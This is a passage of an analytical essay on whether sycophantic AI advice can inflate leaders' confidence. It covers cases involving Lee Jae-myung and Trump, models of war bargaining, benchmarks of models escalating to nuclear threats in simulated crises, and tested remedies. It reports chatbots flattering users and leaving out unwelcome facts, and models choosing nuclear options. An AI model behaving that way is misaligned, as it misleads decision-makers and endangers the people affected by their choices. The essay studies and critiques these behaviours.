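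The letter is a request from Trump's political opponents, so it isn't evidence that Grok influenced him. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Democrats won the House in November, so Raskin and Garcia may soon be able to press harder. UNN's *Congress members demand that Trump preserve correspondence with artificial intelligence* reported that they were expected to take over the judiciary and oversight committees if Democrats won.

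Trump himself has said little about his personal use of AI. When reporters on Air Force One asked about it, he said he did use AI. Asked how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that," according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*.

### President Lee asks Gemini

The South Korean case is much better documented because President Lee Jae-myung published the AI's answer himself. In October 2026, South Korea launched an agency to investigate serious crimes, and its chief attended Lee's Cabinet meeting on 20 October. Heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away from these meetings. The opposition objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his officials, so its chief shouldn't attend a meeting the president runs. The next day, Lee answered his critics on X under the heading "I asked Gemini", according to The Korea Times'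 *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026).

聯合新聞網's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯* (2026) reprints the whole post. The post quotes the constitution and a law that puts the heads of all central government agencies under the president's supervision. It calls the objection sophistry and says that keeping the chiefs out would place investigators beyond democratic control. It doesn't address the critics' worry that regular meetings with the president could make investigators look less independent, and it doesn't include Lee's question to Gemini.

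Na Kyung-won, an opposition legislator, then published an answer she had received from Gemini. According to that answer, using the president's supervisory powers to justify the chiefs' attendance could threaten their political neutrality. She accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question".

Na overstated the AI's answer, though. OhmyNews' *이재명 AI 답변에 보수야권 "대통령을 제미나이로 바꾸자* points out that the answer mentioned impeachment only as a possibility if the president used his powers to pressure individual investigations. Na dropped that condition and said that the attendance was grounds for impeachment. A user can therefore turn a fairly careful answer into support for her view even when the chatbot isn't sycophantic.

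#### What the questions did

Another opposition politician, Kim Jae-won, disclosed his questions as well as the answers, which makes his conversation the most useful for studying framing. OhmyNews' *대통령이 썼다고 비난하더니… 국힘 최고위 등장한 '제미나이'* describes how it went:

- Kim asked whether the attendance wasn't likely to destroy public trust in the fairness and independence of investigations. Gemini said that the law could be read as allowing it, but that it could create the impression that investigators weren't independent, so the government should be careful.
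- He added that Lee was himself a defendant in criminal cases. Gemini's answer became harsher. It said that applying the ordinary rules in such a situation would invite strong suspicion that the government was undermining the rule of law.
- He suggested that Gemini would make a better president than Lee. Gemini declined to agree, and said that elected officials should make such decisions.

Kim's first question shows the effect of framing. Lee's published answer was about legal authority and Kim's was about public trust. The two answers are compatible, since a practice can be lawful and still make people suspicious. Each politician got accurate-sounding support because the answer he received dealt mainly with the part of the dispute that suited him. If the defence minister asks whether she has the authority to close the strait, she may likewise get a confident yes that has no bearing on whether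 closing it is wise.

The second answer is harder to classify because Lee's status as a defendant is relevant, and a good lawyer who learned of it might well have become more critical too. The third exchange shows that Gemini's answers didn't always agree with what Kim put to it.

The politicians may have received different answers for reasons besides framing. Two Carnegie Endowment researchers, Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, have noted that chatbots can respond differently to identical questions. A spokesman for Lee's opponents suggested that Lee's earlier conversations might also have shaped the reply.

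Politicians also choose which answers to publish. Suppose Gemini's answers were random and equally likely to favour either side, whoever was asking. A politician willing to ask up to three times would have a 7 in 8 chance of getting at least one favourable answer to post. So it is only weak evidence of sycophancy that each published answer suited the politician who posted it. A fair test would ask Gemini neutral and leading versions of the question many times, from accounts with no history, and count all the answers.

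#### What Lee's office said

Lee's office denied that he was relying on AI to govern. His senior secretary for public relations, Sung Ki-hong, said Lee had used Gemini only to check facts about the law. Lee said he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics were wrong about basic logic and facts.

The dates support him. According to Pressian's *청와대 "대통령이 AI에 물어 국정운영? 사실 호도·왜곡"*, Lee had already defended the practice at a televised Cabinet meeting on 13 October, eight days before the post. Gemini can't have given him an opinion he already held, though it may have made him more certain of it.

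More troublingly, the same article reports that an official, when asked by a reporter, confirmed that the strongest expressions in the post, including "sophistry", were also the president's own thoughts. Readers of a post headed "I asked Gemini" would naturally have taken those words for the AI's assessment. This is a real example of borrowed authority, though it doesn't seem to have worked very well, since the use of Gemini itself became a scandal.

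Lee's post named specific articles of law, so a sceptical reader could confirm that they existed and said what he claimed. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom a journalist interviewed about the case, says in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026) that people can always look up the sources a chatbot mentions. But looking up the articles wouldn't have revealed the argument about public trust that the post left out.

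Two newspapers, the Hankyoreh and the Kyunghyang Shinmun, urged Lee to reconsider, and a civic group had objected on 15 October, before Gemini was involved. His office called the concerns excessive. The agency's chief attended the Cabinet again on 27 October, according to The Korea Times' *Investigation body chief attends Cabinet meeting for 2nd time amid controversy* (2026). But Lee had rejected the same objection before he posted Gemini's answer, so his refusal to change course can't be attributed to the AI. He may also be right, and no later event will show whether the chiefs ought to attend.

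There is one hint that AI had replaced some human advice. Before taking office, Lee said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times. That would matter if his aides used to raise objections while doing the research. But he doesn't seem to trust chatbots blindly. One of the legislators who mocked him recalled that Lee had complained only months earlier about Gemini giving odd answers.

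### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, and the war went worse than Trump had expected. Some people have wondered whether sycophantic AI contributed to the misjudgement.

The American military used AI in the war. In June, the Pentagon's head of AI said that the military had used Grok to help deploy forces and select targets, as Antena 3 reports. But choosing targets is different from judging whether a war will succeed, and the public doesn't know whether anyone involved in the decision to attack asked a chatbot to judge that.

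The claim about sycophancy comes from commentary. Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* offers what he calls a "hot take". It begins with a remark he overheard from a diplomat, who presumed that the United States had used AI in its strategy. Marcus then suggests three reasons the AI might have given poor strategic advice, including that it tells users their ideas are great. He writes that it is "not altogether difficult to imagine" senior defence officials succumbing to this. That is plausible, but he gives no evidence that it happened.

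An AI might equally have warned the people planning the war, but no one has published what any chatbot told them. One of Marcus's readers commented that, just before the war, they had asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek how likely the United States was to replace Iran's regime with one it found tolerable, and that DeepSeek put the odds at basically zero. This is a single anecdote, and the reader may have worded the question in a way that invited a pessimistic answer.

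The letter from Raskin and Garcia cites an American strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, and allegations that overreliance on AI contributed to it. It also mentions a chatbot-based intelligence report that got a Chinese ship's cargo wrong. If these accounts are accurate, people deferred to incorrect AI output, which can happen without any sycophancy.

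#### Warnings that reached the president

The best-supported explanation for the decision to attack doesn't involve AI. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that American intelligence agencies did their job. They warned of risks to the region, including to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and produced analysis that complicated the case for war.

In early February, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued in Washington that Iran's military could be shattered quickly and that its government might then collapse. Trump's CIA director reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical", and his secretary of state dismissed it with a swear word. America's top general set out the operational risks without recommending for or against an attack, and Trump decided to go ahead with it.

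The article uses the term "permission capture" for when a leader hears accurate warnings but gives more weight to whoever makes action sound easy. It considers a kinder explanation, that Trump faced conflicting assessments and made a defensible judgement that turned out badly, but rejects it because most senior security officials flatly denied that force could achieve regime change. The argument depends on press accounts of private meetings, and officials who opposed a failed war have a strong incentive to tell reporters that they did.

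If the account is right, the president received warnings in time, and they were independent of Netanyahu. They failed because he could ignore them with few immediate consequences. A foreign leader and loyal advisers gave him the validation that mattered. An AI could have added to it without anyone knowing, but AI isn't needed to explain what happened.

Trump's confidence may also have come from his success in Venezuela. According to RTVI's *Трамп перед захватом Мадуро встретился с Маском и советовался с Grok*, TIME's article argues that capturing Maduro convinced him that bold decisions pay off where caution had failed, and that the war with Iran then showed how quickly such confidence can turn into hubris. The journalist Jonathan Swan, who co-wrote a book on Trump's presidency, also sees "a very extreme version" of hubris in the war. In an interview published by Michigan Public (2026), Swan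 says Trump realises that the war hasn't gone as Netanyahu promised or as Trump himself expected. A successful raid is a much more persuasive reason for confidence than a chatbot's compliment, although one success is a poor guide to a war against a larger and better-armed country.

Trump's own forecast is difficult to score. He had told several news outlets that the attacks would last around four to six weeks. When TIME asked why the war had gone on longer, he said, "I could have stopped then, but I wanted to go further," according to Ya Libnan's *5 takeaways from Trump's combative Time interview* (2026). The forecast didn't fail if he did change the plan, but his answer could also be a way to avoid admitting that he was wrong.

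In November, about nine months after the decision to attack Iran, Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, a correction he couldn't ignore. He listed the war among the reasons, and when his interviewer quoted Vice President JD Vance's view that the war was why they lost, he said, "I don't disagree with it," according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). The result showed him that voters disliked the war and its effect on petrol prices, not that he had misjudged Iran.

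### How many leaders use AI for decisions?

The consulting firm Deloitte found in 2026 that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions, according to TechTarget. Deloitte surveyed more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders.

An executive could truthfully say yes after using a chatbot to summarise contracts, or after asking one whether to buy a competitor. Only the second use carries much risk of the feedback loop. Executives may also exaggerate. TechTarget cites a survey by another consultancy, BCG, in which half of chief executives believed their job security depended on a successful AI strategy. These executives have a motive to say they use AI themselves.

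Most of the AI use that politicians have disclosed is for research and drafting. Senator Tommy Tuberville told The Washington Post that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects like Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Representative Anna Paulina Luna defended her staff's use of AI after text generated by Claude appeared in a summary of an amendment to a defence bill. A senator who learns about Medicare this way may pick up some errors, but he isn't asking the chatbot to approve a plan.

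### Why these cases prove little

If AI use is as common as Deloitte's figure suggests, it will precede many bad decisions by coincidence. Suppose executives consult a chatbot before 60% of mergers and the advice never affects the outcome. Then about 60% of failed mergers will have involved a chatbot, and a journalist who looks for examples will find plenty. To judge the advice's effect, the journalist would also need to know how often executives consulted chatbots before mergers that succeeded.

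Those successes rarely make the news. For example, if 1,000 leaders each consult an AI about a major decision, and the advice halves the failure rate from 20% to 10%, there will be 100 failures and 900 successes. If the press reports half of the failures but only one in fifty of the successes, readers will hear about 50 failures and 18 successes. Nearly three quarters of the cases they know about will be failures, even though the AI's advice prevented 100 others.

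Leaders' conversations with AI are private, so the public learns only what someone chooses to reveal. An anonymous official described Trump's session with Grok, and Lee published an answer that supported him. A leader who dropped a favorite plan because a chatbot raised a decisive objection would have little reason to tell anyone, so there would be almost no record of AI advice at its most useful.

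Even a complete transcript wouldn't show what a leader would have done without the AI. Researchers can withhold a chatbot from half the participants in an experiment, but the decision to capture Maduro was made only once. The closest comparison is Trump's own behaviour before the December meeting, and he had already authorised the CIA to operate in Venezuela by then.

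## How could an overconfident leader cause a catastrophe?

An overconfident defence minister can do more harm than an overconfident chief executive, because she can start a war rather than just ruin a company. How much harm she does depends partly on whether another government gives way, negotiates or fights. War is the best-studied way for one person's misjudgement to cause very large harm. A newer and more speculative way is misjudging whether an AI system is safe to release.

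### The bargain that overconfidence can destroy

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why countries fight when fighting is so costly. Even if nobody knows who would win, there is usually some division of the prize that both sides would prefer to the gamble of war.

Suppose the minister's country and its neighbour are arguing over how to share the strait. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the winner would take the whole strait. A war would cost each side the equivalent of 10% of the strait's value.

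1. Fighting is worth 50% − 10% = 40% of the strait to each side on average, so neither will accept less than 40%.
2. Together they claim 80%, which leaves 20% to bargain over.
3. Any split between 40–60 and 60–40 is therefore at least as good for both sides as fighting.

Now suppose advisers persuade each side that its chance of winning is 65%, though the real odds haven't changed. Each expects 55% from a war, so their claims add up to 110% and no split can satisfy both.

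If p and q are the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning, and c and d are their costs, a settlement exists when (p − c) + (q − d) is no more than 1. The two estimates can therefore add up to as much as 100% plus the combined costs, which is 120% here. One leader's overconfidence can be enough to exceed that limit. If the neighbour correctly puts its chance at 50%, no settlement exists once the minister puts hers above 70%.

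The calculation assumes that the two countries can divide what they are arguing about and that neither leader likes taking risks with it. Fearon thinks both assumptions usually hold, because countries can balance a deal with money or concessions on other issues.

### Misjudging whether the other side will fight

The minister has made a different mistake. She has claimed that the neighbour would back down without a war, not that she would win one. Fearon shows that this kind of misjudgement can cause a war even when both sides agree about who would win.

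Suppose the strait is worth 100 and negotiation would give the minister half of it. If she closes the strait and the neighbour backs down, she gets 70. If the neighbour fights, each side has an even chance of winning the whole strait, but the war does her 60 worth of damage, so fighting is worth −10 to her on average. Closing the strait is therefore better than negotiating only if the neighbour is more than 75% likely to back down.

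At her original estimate of 60%, closure was worth 38 (0.6 × 70 − 0.4 × 10), so she should have negotiated. At 90%, it seems to be worth 62, so she goes ahead. If 60% was right, she is taking a 40% risk of war that she believes is 10%.

A leader could ask a neighbouring country whether it would fight, but that country would have a reason to say yes even if it were bluffing. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austria-Hungary threatening Serbia or taking military measures against it. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected Russia to bluster.

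To convince a sceptical minister, the neighbour might have to do something a bluffing country would hesitate to do, such as mobilising its troops. Fearon points out that such signals can raise the risk of war. A chatbot that helped the minister explain away the neighbour's verbal warnings could therefore leave the neighbour with only these more dangerous ways to correct her, though this is an inference.

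### Do overconfident leaders start more wars?

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chance of winning at 50% if it attacked immediately. Russia refused to make any real compromise over Korea or Manchuria and lost the war.

Fearon attributes much of the disagreement between Russia and Japan to Japan's better intelligence service and to the fact that only Japan knew how good its army had become. Most European observers shared Russia's view. An AI adviser that had read everything in print in 1904 would probably have agreed with the tsar even if it had no tendency to flatter him.

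Fearon also criticizes the idea that overconfidence explains war. He argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate of who would win, and that a leader who learns that her rival also expects to win should wonder what the rival knows. War can also start without any misjudgement, for example if a declining country fears that a rising one will break any deal once it is stronger. If leaders keep disagreeing, the cause might be secrets, as it partly was in 1904, or bias. Fearon notes that the historian Geoffrey Blainey blamed, among other things, leaders' tendency to surround themselves with yes-men. A sycophantic chatbot could have the same effect.

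Some experimental evidence links confidence to aggression. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) asked 130 men, mostly students at a Californian university, to act as US president in three imaginary crises: a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America. For each crisis, the men chose to make concessions, negotiate or use force, then rated how likely their choice was to succeed. The more confident men chose more aggressive options.

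Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they measured confidence and couldn't tell whether it was excessive, because nobody knows whether an imaginary raid would have worked. The participants were also rating a policy they had just chosen, so some may have become confident because they had chosen force, rather than choosing force because they were confident.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers did measure overconfidence. Players acted as political leaders in a dispute. The men overestimated their chances of success, though the women did not, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Johnson and colleagues warn that some players may simply have been trying to win the game. Neither experiment randomly varied people's confidence, so neither shows that confidence caused the aggression.

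Historians often find overconfidence on the eve of wars, but to show that it causes war they would also need to look at crises that ended peacefully. Some leaders in those crises may have been just as overconfident and avoided war because the other side gave way. Confidence can also bring advantages. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* notes that a confident leader attracts allies who might otherwise stay out, and that a leader who believes her own bluff is less likely to give it away. *Fortune Favours the Bold* uses a computer simulation of competing states to argue that overconfidence can be beneficial in war.

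Even if overconfidence helps a country on average, it can still cause occasional disasters. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* is most concerned about nuclear-armed rulers who face few institutional limits and choose advisers for loyalty. It also warns that conflict becomes more likely when both sides believe their technology is superior, since at least one of them must be wrong.

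### How language models behave in simulated crises

An AI adviser could make war more likely by agreeing with an aggressive leader, or by favouring aggressive options whoever is asking. Only the second kind of adviser would push a cautious minister towards force, because a sycophantic one would support her caution. Almost all the crisis tests so far measure how aggressive the model itself is.

CSIS, an American think tank, produced an early benchmark, or standard set of test questions, with 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. Its *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that some models favoured escalation much more than others, and that all were more likely to recommend it to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. The technical paper, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), lists Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5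 Pro and Qwen2 72B among the most escalatory models, but their developers have since replaced all three.

A later benchmark from CSIS and the company Scale AI covers newer models. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied which country faced the decision, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

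In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and actual use made up less than 2% of each model's answers. The average rate was 31% when North Korea faced the decision and 10% when the United States did. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may be strategically sensible, and they had no human answers for comparison.

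The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who asked only once could not tell whether she had received the model's usual answer.

Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. The version that mentioned a strategic strike significantly increased nuclear choices in three models, by up to 8 percentage points. This shows that wording can affect a model's choices, but the test doesn't measure sycophancy because the added sentences described the situation, not a leader's opinion.

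#### Models playing leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minor gesture to complete surrender.

Some of the models' errors resembled the minister's. In one game, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but it used them in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure that the deadline caused the change. If it did, the deadline the minister announced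 on television could have a similar effect on advice about what to do next.

These models had no user to please, so sycophancy can't explain their aggression. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, trace the aggression to the models' training text, which contains far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had suggested the same explanation for why most models rarely de-escalated, even in neutral scenarios.

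*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the goals of the game may matter more. In their game, AI models running two nuclear-armed countries found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models started using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their models could write their own moves while Payne's had to choose from a list, so they can't say which difference between the two games mattered.

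This explanation is worrying for a leader who gives her AI adviser a goal. If she asks how to make the closure work, she has already ruled out backing down. The model might then recommend a dangerous step even if it has no general preference for force.

#### What a test of agreement would need

To measure a model's tendency to agree with the minister, researchers could give it two versions of the same crisis, one saying that she favours closing the strait and the other that she favours arbitration. If the model recommended closure in 60% of runs of the first version and 20% of runs of the second, the 40-point gap would show how far its advice follows her opinion. A general leaning towards force would instead raise both figures. The researchers would need many runs of each version because the answers vary so much.

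Counting recommendations would miss some kinds of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists seven forms, including leaving out uncomfortable facts, matching the user's certainty and giving up a sound position under pressure. A model could recommend arbitration every time and still understate the risk of war to a confident minister.

She may also ask a chatbot to predict how the neighbour will react. In a war game reported in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), models playing Russia tended to behave very rationally, which can understate the effect of leaders' psychology and political instability. A chatbot might therefore predict that the neighbour's cabinet will back down because fighting would be irrational, even if its prime minister would rather fight than look weak.

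### Humans who make the final decision

Governments have mostly responded to the danger of AI in nuclear decisions by promising to keep humans in charge. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have made some version of this promise. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but added that chatbots already advise human strategists.

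Erskine and Miller argue that keeping a human "in the loop" isn't enough. A leader who can't check how an AI reached its conclusions may merely endorse them. Keeping a human in the loop also does little about the minister's problem, since she is that human and the AI has strengthened her own belief.

A large government may have several such loops. Erskine and Miller note that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which could each use different AI systems and send the president competing assessments. Comparing these assessments might expose a mistake that would go unnoticed with only one system, but the president could also pick the one he liked best.

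AI could affect nuclear decisions even if nobody asked it for advice. If it helps a country find its rival's hidden missile launchers or submarines, its leaders may become more confident that a first strike would succeed. The rival may fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to use them first. Erskine and Miller don't expect AI to make nuclear forces massively vulnerable in the foreseeable future, and they acknowledge that it can also have stabilising effects. They say their broader forecast that AI will increasingly inform decisions to go to war is speculative.

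International talks have largely overlooked the use of AI in deciding whether to start a war. Erskine and Miller find that most proposed limits on military AI concern battlefield weapons, although 61 countries endorsed a non-binding document in Seoul in 2024 that mentions the risk of AI making conflict more likely. An AI that helps a leader make this decision looks much like ordinary office software, so it attracts less attention than an armed drone.

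### Asking an AI whether AI is safe

The head of an AI company might ask one of its own models whether a new system is safe to release. A government minister might ask the same about a system for detecting missile launches. Nobody has publicly documented a catastrophe or near miss that began this way, so this scenario is inferred from what is known about sycophancy and shared errors.

The executive may already want the answer to be yes, because a competitor is about to release its own system and investors are waiting. *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that a model that infers a user's view may overstate its confidence in that view. A company's existing model may also share training data and methods with the new one, so it could miss the new model's mistakes, as happened when Kim and colleagues had models grade each other.

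Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new systems have a dangerous flaw. An independent test that catches 80 of them, and never rejects a safe system, will pass 920 systems, 20 of them dangerous, so the risk that an approved system is dangerous is about 2%. If the company's own model catches only 20 of the flaws, it will pass 980 systems, 80 of them dangerous, and the risk is about 8%. An executive who mistakes the model's check for an independent test will underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly four.

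People can make similar mistakes without an AI's help, as OpenAI did when it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft whose promoters kept insisting that its problems could be overcome. Osprey crashes have killed more than 60 people.

A flaw in a popular AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, while aircraft flaws show up one crash at a time. Whether an AI flaw leads to a catastrophe depends on what the model can do and how quickly the company can withdraw it. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, but a company could do much less about a model that criminals had already copied or that had helped someone make a weapon.

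### Why a catastrophe may still be unlikely

Several checks would have to fail together before a private misjudgement led to war. Suppose the minister's staff, her cabinet, the legislature and the neighbour's warnings each have a 30% chance of failing to stop a bad plan. If they fail independently, all four will fail in about 0.8% of cases.

The danger is greater if the same thing weakens all four checks on a leader. Suppose that in one crisis in ten, an overconfident leader acts in secret and ignores everyone, so each check has an 80% chance of failing. In the other nine, the chance is about 24%. Each check still fails 30% of the time overall, but the chance that all four fail rises to about 4.4%.

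Deterrence also discourages mistakes, because the likely punishment is terrible and easy to foresee. If a war would do each side damage equal to 60% of the strait's value, some settlement would be better for both than fighting, even if each were 90% sure of winning, since each would expect to gain only 30% of that value from war.

The prospect of heavy losses also makes it harder to justify gambling that the neighbour will back down. If the minister would lose 500 in a nuclear war, compared with 60 in the earlier war, she would need to be more than 96% sure that the neighbour would back down before closing the strait was worth the risk. This would stop her if she were 90% sure, but not if further conversations made her 99% sure. Deterrence would also work less well on a leader who wrongly believed that the other side couldn't retaliate.

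AI might also make leaders less overconfident. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice tends to improve judgement, though perhaps not where someone's ego is at stake. If accurate advice lowered each side's estimate of its chance of winning from 65% to 50%, a settlement would become possible again.

Better information helps most when both sides have it. In 1904, Japan's excellent intelligence gave its leaders a realistic view of the war, while Russia remained overconfident. Japan couldn't easily have corrected the Russians without revealing military secrets that would help Japan win.

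## What could keep an AI-advised leader's confidence accurate?

A remedy could change the chatbot's answers, how the minister questions it, the people she hears from or the rules she works under. Researchers have tested changes to chatbots and prompts much more than changes to institutions. Unfortunately, a leader who no longer wants criticism can undo most changes to a chatbot.

### Asking instead of telling

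In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how the wording of a prompt affects sycophancy. They took 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each in ten other ways, including plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") and convictions ("I am convinced that..."). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times each, and two models graded the answers from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and avoiding disagreement.

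Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Answers to the other wordings scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale, with plain statements producing the least sycophancy and stated convictions the most. This supports one step of the feedback loop, in which a minister who grows more certain and says so will probably get a more agreeable answer.

Software can reword a leader's statement before a model answers it. In one version, a separate model turned the user's statement into a question and passed on only the question. In another, a single model rewrote the statement and then answered it. Both methods reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Using a separate model worked best, perhaps because the answering model's input didn't show how sure the user was.

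The scoring may exaggerate the benefit of rewording, because the graders looked for agreement with the user's view and a bare question contains no view to agree with. The topics also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show that rewording makes advice more accurate. Each test was one message and one reply, whereas the minister talked to her chatbot for a week.

A question can also be leading. Software that only rewrites statements would leave "What would make the closure work?" unchanged, so someone would have to notice that the real decision is whether to close the strait at all.

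### Training the model

GPT-4o was clearly more sycophantic in these tests than the two newer models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the paper, suggests developers may have trained the newer models against sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a document describing one way to do this, a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

Such a signal can change which answer wins in training. In the earlier example, the answer that left out the defence treaty won by 8 to 7 when accuracy and users' liking counted equally. Suppose a third signal, with the same weight, scores resistance to sycophancy, and that answer gets 4 while the answer that mentioned the treaty gets 9. The answer with the treaty now wins by 7.7 to 6.7.

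But the grader has to recognise the sycophancy, and an omitted fact, such as a treaty, is harder to spot in a single answer than praise is. A developer could find more of these omissions by sending the model the same problem from users with opposite views and comparing the facts it gives each of them.

Better AI training may not be enough on its own. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found some in which the AI had undermined users' ability to make decisions, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Users had at first rated even these conversations favourably. Anthropic concluded that reducing sycophancy wouldn't remove the risk, which also comes from how the user and the AI interact.

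### Why a colder tone and an "AI" label failed

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, neither a machine-like tone nor a label saying that an AI had written the reply significantly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right. The researchers varied tone by having GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the voice of a close friend without changing its content. This helps explain the result, because a user who ignored the friendly phrases would still have read that she had done nothing wrong.

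A colder tone, without compliments, could make bad advice more persuasive. Sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, and a minister might find unemotional prose more objective. However, the experiment on tone found no sign of this effect.

The label showed who had written the reply, but not which way the reply was likely to be wrong. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a label that described the bias, such as "this assistant tends to favour the view you express". Such a label might work better, because it could lead people to discount agreement in particular, as the suspicious users did in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues.

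### Why disagreement alone isn't enough

A chatbot that objects to everything is no more informative than one that agrees with everything. The minister would hear an objection whether her plan was good or bad, so the objection shouldn't change her confidence. A useful chatbot objects more often to bad plans than to good ones. Suppose it objects to 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. If she is 90% confident that her plan is good, an objection should reduce her confidence to 69%.

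A leader may also stop using a chatbot that annoys her. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without saying which was which, and then choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

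These conversations were about personal problems, and a minister planning a naval operation may care more about objectivity. Nearly half the participants chose one of the other two AIs. Some of the irritation that challenging chatbots cause may come from their manner, so leaders might keep using a polite one for longer. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), one participant found it "strange" that a chatbot questioned a decision not to vote, while others called its tone "snarky" or "rude".

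A neutral chatbot may not make people less certain than a sycophantic one does. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of a neutral one.

Certainty also stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, which is some evidence against a fast-growing feedback loop. But this is a weak test of the minister's case, because the AI kept no memory between sessions and participants chose from 16 personal topics, so they didn't have to return to the same belief each time.

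### AI as a critic

*The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by two retired officers at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, proposes an AI "Chief Skeptic" for military planners and national security leaders. The Chief Skeptic would use the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method from the CIA analyst Richards Heuer in which the user lists several explanations or predictions and checks how well each piece of evidence fits each one.

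The minister might list three predictions: the neighbour backs down within a week, holds out for months, or fights. The neighbour's weak currency fits backing down, but it also fits fighting if an unpopular government would welcome a war as a distraction, so it supports her hunch less than she thought. The defence treaty fits holding out or fighting better than backing down.

The Chief Skeptic would also reject phrases such as "we feel strongly" and demand a probability. The article argues that calculating the risk of disaster would have made the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger nearly indefensible. But the probability people give can be wrong. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, found that some managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. An AI that accepted the managers' figure would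 have made the launch look safer.

The article offers no test of the Chief Skeptic, but several experiments have put AI critics into group discussions.

#### Groups of equals

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three strangers a version of the hiring task in which each member holds different information. Some groups had an AI facilitator that hadn't been told which candidate was best. It summarised what people had said, prompted quiet members and argued for another option when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

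All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without AI and 56.5% of groups with it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only one of them had known, compared with 1.7 without AI.

Córdova and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from the AI's objections, because the same AI also gave summaries and prompts. Groups also had to vote unanimously to count as successful, and the AI made unanimity more likely. Some groups may therefore have improved because a doubtful third member agreed with the other two, not because the group discovered anything new. Still, the AI helped people without supplying the answer, which is encouraging for a cabinet that can't put secret information into a chatbot.

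#### Groups with a boss

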